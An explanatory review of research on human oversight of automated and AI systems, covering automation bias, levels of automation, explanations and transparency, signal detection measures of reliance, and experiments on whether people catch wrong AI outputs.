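# Explanations, transparency and whether people challenge AI outputs when most of the work is automated

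## What it means to challenge an automated result

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person is responsible for an AI system's outputs, watches them, and steps in when one is wrong. Research on whether people can do this began with pilots and control-room operators who supervised automatic equipment. It now also covers physicians who read scans with AI help, analysts who receive finished analyses, and lay people in online experiments. Much of the recent work concerns explanations, because seeing why a system reached a result seems likely to help a person notice when the result is wrong.

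In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used an algorithm that gave benefit applicants a fraud-risk score and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that a civil servant had to review each high-scoring file by hand, but the system gave no information about why the score was high. According to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, people who tried to find out what mistake they had made could not get an answer, because the civil servant handling their file didn't have one.

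Cases like this one suggest that when a system does most of the work and gives no reasons, the people responsible let its result stand. This combines a claim about automation with a claim about explanation, and either could be true without the other. It also doesn't follow that people will challenge more results once they have explanations. If the Dutch reviewers' screens had listed nationality among the reasons for a score, some reviewers might have protested, but others might have taken it as a justification and approved the flag sooner. The second reaction is plausible because, by EDRi's account, the tax authorities also searched by hand for all applicants of a certain nationality after suspicions about some of them.

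To challenge an output is to question, check, correct or reject it instead of simply accepting it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if signs of trouble are available and the person notices them and reads them correctly. Intervention requires authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the time available. For example, a radiologist who sees that an AI tool has missed a haemorrhage must be able to change the report. The Dutch reviewers lacked the first of these requirements. Other arrangements lack the last, so people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it. Throughout, checking takes time, and an explanation is itself a sign that a person can misread.

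### Levels and stages of automation

What a person can challenge, and when, depends on how much of the task the system does. The standard scale for this comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an engineering study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, where an operator on the surface works a manipulator arm through a computer. The scale's ten levels run from no help to full autonomy. The wording below follows a later version, reproduced in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025). The right-hand column adds what a person who disagrees can still do at each level.

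| Level | What the computer does | How a person can object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | There is no output to object to |
| 2 | Lists every option | Choose freely |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choose among them, or look outside the list |
| 4 | Proposes one option | Decline to take it up |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal once the person approves | Refuse approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Veto before the deadline |
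| 7 | Acts, then reports | Undo or repair |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Ask, then repair |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Repair, if a report comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

If a reviewer does nothing, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upward, a person can challenge an action only after it has happened, and from level 8 they may not know there is anything to challenge.

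A single number describes most systems only crudely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. An AI tool that highlights suspect regions on head CT images and gives a probability of bleeding is highly automated in its analysis, but a physician still handles the diagnosis and treatment. A data analyst might instead choose a procedure herself and leave its execution entirely to software. Both systems could get the same middling number on the ten-level scale, but to challenge the result, the physician has to question a finding, while the analyst has to question whether the software did what she asked.

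The stages also show how narrow the evidence on explanations is. In Ziadeh and Knoche's survey, the studies of systems that automated a whole analysis were all at levels 4 and 5. Those systems produced one recommendation, which the person accepted or rejected. Most of the conversational tools were at level 3 and offered several options. An AI agent, which uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little direction in between, can cover all four stages before anyone looks at its work. It is an open question whether findings about yes-or-no recommendations apply to such agents.

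### Automation bias

The best-known reason people fail to object is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of looking for evidence themselves. The idea comes from cockpit research, where Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it in 1998 by the two kinds of error it produces. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong cue despite other information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a pilot flying on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

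In an earlier experiment by the same group, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *Philosophy & Technology*) cites these figures and proposes a new way to classify automation bias, based on what the person did with the contrary evidence.

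In weak automation bias, a person has access to contrary evidence but does not consult it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a study by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. When the system's advice was wrong, omission errors in the simpler scenarios rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

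A pending lawsuit in Kentucky may be an example of the same thing outside the laboratory. Police arrested a man for check fraud in 2024 after a face-recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint alleges that the detective relied on the match alone, although department policy treats a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If the allegations are true, evidence that he was not at the bank existed before the arrest, but nobody looked for it. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked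 to the technology in recent years.

In strong automation bias, a person knows the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times. In the other 38 cases, about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, it replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

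One might doubt that the pathologists were biased. A person who is unsure, and who has seen the system do well, may be reasonable to defer to it, even though some of those deferrals will turn out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, sees an AI score that says otherwise, and gives way, although he knows that the system's data contain few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's. The example shows poorly calibrated trust because the officer knew about this gap in the data. A bad outcome alone would not show it, since a reasonable decision can also turn out badly. For the pathologists we have mainly outcomes, and deferring was wrong only somewhat more often than right (38 against 29), so some doubt about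 their bias remains.

In a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), advice labelled as coming from an AI led some players to act against their own judgment. Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

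On Jovchevski and colleagues' account, accepting a wrong output is not automation bias if the reviewer had no contrary evidence within reach, or if the workload made it unreasonable to look for it. Unless the Dutch reviewers could have recognised a wrong score from the file with reasonable effort, saying they had automation bias would blame them for a defect in the system they worked in.

The weak and strong forms require different help. Someone who has not looked at the evidence may need only a pointer to it. But a person who has looked and still trusts the machine more than their own judgment already has what a good explanation would supply, and further explanation can make them trust the machine even more. In one experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, then explained why the aid might err, which increased their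 trust in it.

The evidence that automation bias is common in ordinary work is weaker than the cockpit figures suggest. Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether an offender would commit another crime. All four studies that found no bias tested professionals on tasks from their own field. A lack of motivation may therefore explain part of the effect. But motivation was not the only difference between the two groups of studies, because most of those that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than judgements about the present.

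### Explanation, transparency and confidence

An explanation is the reason a system gives for a particular output. Transparency is information about how the system works, what it used, how reliable it is and what it did, whether or not this justifies the output. In the benefits case, an explanation might have been that the income on a form did not match the tax return. Transparency might have been a note that the model used nationality, or a record of how many flagged families had turned out to be innocent. The explanation would have let a reviewer check one file, while the record could have led the reviewer to doubt every flag.

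Researchers use the terms "explainability" and "transparency" in different ways. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats explainability as a part of transparency. Explainability provides the reasons for a past action, while "display transparency" shows in real time what the system is doing. In a fast-moving situation, an operator may have time only for the display. Researchers in explainable AI make a related distinction between local explanations, which concern one output, and global explanations, which describe the model as a whole.

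Four types of explanation recur in the experiments:

- Feature importance lists the inputs that counted most towards a result and how much each one counted. (Ziadeh and Knoche reserve the term for weights across the whole model and call the version for a single case "feature contribution".)
- An image heat map colours the regions of a picture that most influenced the output.
- Similar cases are past examples that resemble the present one, usually shown with their outcomes.
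- A written rationale is a text that gives reasons in ordinary language, as chatbots commonly do.

None of these is necessarily a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what produced the output. A written rationale in particular can be fluent and plausible but have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

A stated confidence, such as "92% likely", can help a person choose which outputs to check more closely, but only if outputs marked 92% are right about 92% of the time. It doesn't give the reason for an output, describe how the system works, or show where in the output to look. Information about uncertainty can still help people reject wrong recommendations. The National Academies cite an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) in which people worked with a software agent that made recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct use of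 its recommendations by 11% and correct rejection of them by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty as well raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%.

People also differ in what they ask for. When conversational data-analysis tools didn't explain how they carried out steps, some users trusted them and others wanted to know the method. In Ziadeh and Knoche's reading, professionals and trained analysts asked about the method, while lay users were content with evidence for the recommendation. This means that lay users, who would be worst at spotting a bad method, are the least likely to ask about it.

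### How to measure a challenge

Whether people challenge automated results appropriately depends on which outputs they accept. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, underreliance is rejecting one that is right, and appropriate reliance is accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Asking people how far they trust a system does not measure this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and that people sometimes rely on systems they do not trust. Counting how often people disagree with a system is also inadequate, since a person who accepts everything from a fairly accurate system will look like a good judge. Of the 22 studies the paper reviewed, 20 used novices, and interventions meant to improve appropriate reliance had mixed results, with seven positive, five negative and six showing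 no clear effect.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, can combine both kinds of error in one measure. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in AI outputs. The paper distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence.

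Call the rejection of a wrong output a hit and the rejection of a right output a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The picture behind the formula is simple. Every output gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong, and wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. In the standard model, where both sets of impressions vary equally, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The position of the threshold is a separate quantity, the criterion:

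c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

With hits and false alarms defined as above, a higher c means a greater reluctance to object.

Now take an invented example. A system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer goes through them under three conditions.

| Condition | Wrong outputs rejected (of 200) | Right outputs rejected (of 800) | H | F | d′ | c | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
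| No explanation | 80 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Persuasive explanation | 40 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 160 |
| Checkable explanation | 140 | 80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 60 |

An explanation can change how often people challenge outputs without making them better at judging which ones to challenge. The persuasive explanation makes the reviewer less willing to object but no better or worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, so 40 more errors get through. The checkable explanation makes the reviewer better at telling them apart, which halves the number of errors that get through without increasing false alarms.

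Overall accuracy would not show this. Without an explanation, the reviewer handles 800 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, the same number as someone who approved everything unread. With the persuasive explanation, the figure rises to 816, because the reviewer wrongly rejects 56 fewer right outputs and misses only 40 more errors. This is an improvement only if a missed error does less than 1.4 times as much harm as a needless objection (56 divided by 40), and a wrongful arrest or a missed haemorrhage surely does more.

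*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the reverse coding, in which accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. For the same set of decisions, this leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. The study also counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, so its rates are not directly comparable with rates over all outputs. In a small test, a reviewer who catches all four errors has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), adds one half to the count and one to the total, which gives 4.5/5, or 0.9. The same paper warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, and recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors.

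Counting only acceptances and rejections also leaves out reviewers who withhold judgement, which is often sensible when they cannot check a result. AI advice seems to discourage people from withholding judgement. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice lowered the rate of withheld judgements by about 16 percentage points and the share of correct answers by about 18 points. Raising the stakes did not reliably change either effect.

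There is some direct evidence that the threshold can move without a change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words, some of them misleading, contained a given theme. One group had no help, one received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one received the recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. A fourth group could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, which measures the threshold, did. Compared with the group that had no help, it fell by 0.19 with a recommendation and by 0.34 with the added explanation and cues, meaning that people needed less evidence to say a theme was present. It did not change significantly in the group that explored the evidence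 with AI help. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the threshold. A hit in this experiment meant detecting a theme, not rejecting an AI error, so the figures do not measure challenge itself.

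## What people do as more of the work is automated

People supervise machines so that someone can step in when the machine fails, but supervising gives them little practice at stepping in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they think people do it slowly and unreliably, but leave people the tasks they could not automate, including taking over in an emergency. Taking over needs more skill than routine work, and an operator who has only watched for months has less of it, because skills fade without use. Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited older research in which even motivated people could pay proper attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happened.

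She also noted that a person cannot repeat a computer's decision in time to check it if the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Someone who receives a finished analysis from an AI agent is in much the same position.

In 2017 the engineer Mica Endsley described a general problem she called the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. They lose what she called situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. Reliability makes the problem worse because a long run of correct results gives people a good reason to check less.

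### Not looking, and looking without taking in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined several of these effects in 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause and order the right repair while keeping the oxygen level in range. One group did this by hand. A second group received an automatic diagnosis, and a third received a diagnosis with a list of actions to take. The fourth group's aid also carried out the actions once the student approved. Instrument readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could log which readings each student checked. They told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

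While the aids were right, students who had one diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% of faults in the manual group, and those with the most automated aid were the fastest. Students with an aid also kept checking, opening on average more than 90% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. The readings they stopped opening over time were mostly useful but unnecessary. They checked less when checking took real effort. For the hardest faults, students could confirm the diagnosis only by trying an action and watching how the system responded, and those whose aid did the repairs tended to skip that step.

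Late in the session the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted it. In the manual group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Only seven of the 18 had failed to check a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings, which plainly contradicted the aid.

In the time logs, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who missed it kept to their usual pace. This suggests that those who missed it had not noticed anything odd, although the result resembles strong automation bias, in which people know the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway.

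To find out what such students had noticed, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened every necessary reading. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly say why.

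Four people is a very small sample, and some of them may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it. However, only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble recalling the readings. If people often look without taking in what they see, a log showing that a reviewer opened a file is weak evidence that the reviewer examined it.

The same experiment tested how trust grows. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed almost complete throughout the recovery. When the aid failed at the end of the session, two of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Students did not accept the wrong diagnosis more often after a longer run of correct ones. Among those with no earlier failure, six of 22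 accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 after 20. Endsley's conundrum would suggest more acceptance after the longer run, but these runs lasted hours, and trust at work builds up over months or years.

### Practice and awareness at higher levels

The first experiment also measured loss of practice by taking the aids away for the last 40 minutes. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves were much better at keeping the oxygen in range than at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse. All the groups were still good at diagnosis, perhaps because even the students with the most automated aid had kept checking its diagnoses. People seem to lose practice at the particular tasks the machine does for them.

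It is less clear whether a higher level of automation makes people accept more wrong results. In the life-support experiment, 43% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed, 50% when it also listed actions and 36% when it carried them out, but these differences were not significant. An earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues summarise, did find an effect among pilots dealing with ice on the wing or tail of a simulated aircraft. Wrong information from an aid made the pilots perform worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid.

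In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared levels of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by how much they automated, ranked the results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means results improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means they got worse with every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
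|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was steepest when automation began to select actions as well as analyse information. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over. But judging by the published table of results, only two of the six measured taking over. Both came from Manzey's laboratory, and one was the life-support experiment.

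The meta-analysis has other limits. It used rankings, which show the direction of an effect but not its size, and the researchers counted any non-significant difference as a tie, so small experiments tended to show no effect. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. More importantly for whether people challenge AI outputs, "taking over" here meant coping after a complete breakdown, which is obvious, whereas a wrong output can look just like a right one. The researchers included the errors closest to a failed challenge, such as following wrong advice, in the situation awareness figure, the weakest of the three.

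Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They regard simple and complex technical systems as different in kind, and think the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. Even in the laboratory, more automation does not always reduce people's awareness of the situation. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people found it harder to recover from a failure when they were not involved in carrying out the task, but letting the machine choose among options was associated with higher awareness and a lower workload. People may have had more time to watch the system when the machine made the choice.

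### When an answer is always available

Operators in control rooms can check the machine's output against their instruments. Many people who use AI can check it only against their own knowledge, and one way they can resist a wrong answer is to admit that they do not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always leave a question unanswered.

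| Experiment | Withheld an answer, no AI | Withheld an answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: same, with prerecorded AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: AI on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

These figures come from conditions with no penalty for a wrong answer, so copying the AI's answer may have been a reasonable guess. In experiments 2 to 4, other participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With AI available, they still withheld only 2% to 8% of their answers.

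When nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2%. Some participants with AI must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. People with AI were also much surer of themselves, with an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it. Their reliance on the AI can be defended only on questions to which they had no answer of their own. They had no particular reason to expect it to be bad at film trivia, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere.

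Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary whether the AI explained its answers, so their results show an effect of advice, not of missing explanations. Some of the AI's wrong answers came with supporting detail. One gave a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* the wrong hairstyle and added that the style was popular in the 1930s, when the film is set. Having to ask for the advice also seemed to make little difference. People withheld only slightly more answers when they had to request it than when it appeared automatically, although this comparison is between separate experiments.

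### Whether missing explanations are to blame

To find out whether missing explanations make people accept more results from highly automated systems, an experiment has to vary both things at once. It needs a system that does little of the work and one that does most of it, each with and without explanations, and it needs wrong outputs for people to catch. If d′ measures how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, explanations matter more at high automation when

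(d′ high, explained − d′ high, unexplained) − (d′ low, explained − d′ low, unexplained) > 0

If the first bracket is positive, that would be enough to justify explaining the outputs of highly automated systems. The whole difference would have to be positive to support the stronger claim that explanations become more important as the machine does more of the work.

*Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) varied both how independently an AI teammate acted and how much it explained. The 44 participants, most of whom had some experience in information technology, each set up small computer networks in a simulator with a teammate. They believed the teammate was an AI, but a researcher was typing its messages from a script. The teammate asked some participants for permission before each action, while with others it announced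 the action and then took it. Everyone did one exercise with a teammate that displayed and explained its commands, and another with a teammate that only reported when it started and finished a task.

The explanations lowered people's opinion of the teammate. On a five-point scale, average trust was 1.77 with explanations and 1.96 without, and perceived competence was 1.67 with and 1.84 without. The teammate's autonomy had no significant effect on either rating and did not change the effect of the explanations. The researchers suggest that messages during a task may have overloaded people.

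This result calls for caution. Averages below 2 mean that most people disagreed that the teammate was trustworthy or competent, which is strange for a teammate that followed a tested script. If the researchers had accidentally reversed the scale, explanations would have raised both ratings. Even if the ratings are right, they do not measure whether people challenge the teammate. Someone may trust a talkative teammate less because it is annoying and still approve whatever it does. Hauptman and colleagues planted no wrong commands, so their experiment cannot show whether explanations would have helped anyone catch one.

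Other experiments included wrong advice but kept the level of automation fixed. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that recommended turns. In the first of two experiments, the aid was right on 28 of the 32 occasions that called for a turn. The 72 students were told that the aid took the rules of navigation into account, including the rule to pass behind the other ship. They followed its turn recommendations 72% of the time when it was right and 68% when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.1, so the students could barely tell good advice from bad.

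The researchers nevertheless conclude that the added information helped, because students in an earlier study without it had followed only 66% of the turn recommendations and had steered less safely. But they had also changed how the aid worked between the two studies, so the information may not be what helped. They also expected students to be more willing to follow a recommendation to break the passing rule if they knew that the aid had taken the rule into account. Students followed such recommendations 61% of the time, but it is unclear whether this was an increase, because the paper gives the earlier study's figure as 48% in one place and 63% in another.

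The second experiment made a proper comparison. All 56 students received the same recommendations, but half of them also saw how confident the aid was in each one. This made no significant difference. Students who saw the confidence ratings followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, and those who did not see them followed 51%. The ratings themselves may be partly responsible:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
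|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but its stated confidence varied by no more than 15. A student who saw 67% on one problem and 76% on another could hardly have guessed that the first recommendation had little more than an even chance of being right and the second was certain to be right. Pharmer and colleagues therefore tested a weak signal of accuracy, and a better-calibrated one might have had a larger effect.

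Showing people the data behind a recommendation seems more promising, because the data can contradict it. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis (Short, 2026), tested this with students who had to decide whether to close a school, which they were to do if they expected at least six inches of snow. Following the automated forecast led to the right decision 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each student used one forecast on its own and another with icons for temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's path.

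In the first experiment, with 208 students, the icons always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so they could not reveal an error. Students trusted the forecasts with icons more from trial to trial, but their decisions were less accurate. The lower accuracy may be partly due to the different snowfall figures used in the forecasts with icons. In the second experiment, with 163 students, the icons matched the snow that actually fell, so a student who read them perfectly could have caught every error. Students followed the forecast less often with the icons, but they were no more accurate. They apparently rejected good forecasts along with bad ones, which would mean the icons made them more willing to reject forecasts but no better at choosing which to reject. The students had a key to the icons but no rule for turning them into inches of snow. Even so, 84% of them preferred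 the forecasts with icons.

Two further experiments had similar results. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation raised trust in an automated aid from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7. People followed the aid in 71% of the cases where it was wrong, and the explanation did not change that rate. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), Gegoff and colleagues gave people advice on missions with uncrewed vehicles. More transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 94% but had no overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice.

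The wider literature is more favourable to transparency. Short reports that a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) found that transparency reduced errors considerably in routine work (an effect size of −1.02) and less when the automation failed (−0.44). But *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an earlier review of five experiments in which additional transparency did not consistently improve operators' performance.

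Very little research has therefore directly tested the claim that people leave automated results unchallenged because they come without explanations. Manzey and colleagues varied how much of the work the machine did but not what it explained. Short, like Pharmer and colleagues, varied the information and kept the machine's share of the work the same. Of these researchers, only Hauptman and colleagues varied both, and they measured opinions of a teammate that had no planted errors. None of these experiments can settle whether the claim is true, though other researchers may have run the full comparison. Much better evidence supports the more modest claim that people accept many wrong results from automated aids even when they can check them.

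## How an explanation can make an output cheaper to check

People may accept a wrong result they could have checked because checking looks like more trouble than it is worth. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into an account of overreliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People can accept an AI's answer with almost no effort, or they can engage with the task by verifying the answer or working out their own. To choose, they weigh the effort of engaging against what they would gain by being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes engaging much easier.

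This could be why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not help. In one, people estimated the nutritional content of a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. To check the AI's answer, they had to estimate a value for each ingredient and add up the values, which is about as much work as judging the whole meal.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which one of a maze's four possible exits connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

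The first experiment compared 170 people who saw only the AI's answer with 170 who also saw the path. The table shows how much seeing the path reduced overreliance, as estimated by a statistical model. The estimates are not in percentage points. Where the interval includes zero, the path may not have helped.

| Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
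| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |

The path clearly helped in the hard mazes, where it also made people's final answers more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such benefit in the easy or medium mazes. The result for easy mazes fits their account, because solving a small maze takes little more effort than following a line through it. But the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in hard mazes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the path helps when the task is hard, but weaker evidence that it helps less when the task is easy.

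The form of the explanation mattered too. In the second experiment, some people got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the drawn path, but people had to map each word onto the maze. They overrelied more than people who saw the drawn path, and no less than people with no explanation. A third, exploratory experiment made mistakes obvious by turning the path blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

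In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They overrelied less when the bonus was higher, with or without the drawn path. In the fifth, 76 people chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and one that also had an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for the drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. These choices involved very small sums, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most.

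These were also unusually good explanations. The drawn path always revealed the error, which is not guaranteed in real systems, and the participants were crowd workers doing a puzzle that some of them enjoyed. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tested the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text, but stopped when no large effect appeared. They think even their harder version, five paragraphs long, was too easy because people could skim it for key words. That may be right, but testing their account requires a way to measure difficulty beforehand, because otherwise researchers can attribute a failure to an easy task after the fact.

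### When a check is worth making

A simple rule can illustrate the account, although Vasconcelos and colleagues did not propose or test it. A person checks an output when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI agent gives an analyst a finished sales report. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the report contains an error (p = 0.05). A check would certainly find the error (q = 1) but would take ten minutes (C = 10), and an error that got through would cause her an hour of extra work (L = 60). The check would save her 0.05 × 1 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, which is less than the ten minutes it takes, so she doesn't check. Now suppose the agent marks the few figures that the conclusion depends on and shows where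 each came from. If this cuts the check to two minutes, less than the three it saves on average, checking becomes worthwhile.

This works only if the short check catches nearly as many errors as the long one. If checking the marked figures reveals only half of the errors, q falls to 0.5 and the average saving to 1.5 minutes, and she is again better off not checking.

The rule also suggests why people challenge outputs less when more of the work is automated. An analyst who cleans the data and chooses the method herself notices many problems as she works. If an agent does this work, she has to reconstruct steps she never saw, which raises C. A good record also lowers p. After several months without a mistake, she might put the chance of an error at 2%, and then even the two-minute check takes longer than the 1.2 minutes it saves on average. She may be right to skip the check, but she will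 then miss an error when one occurs.

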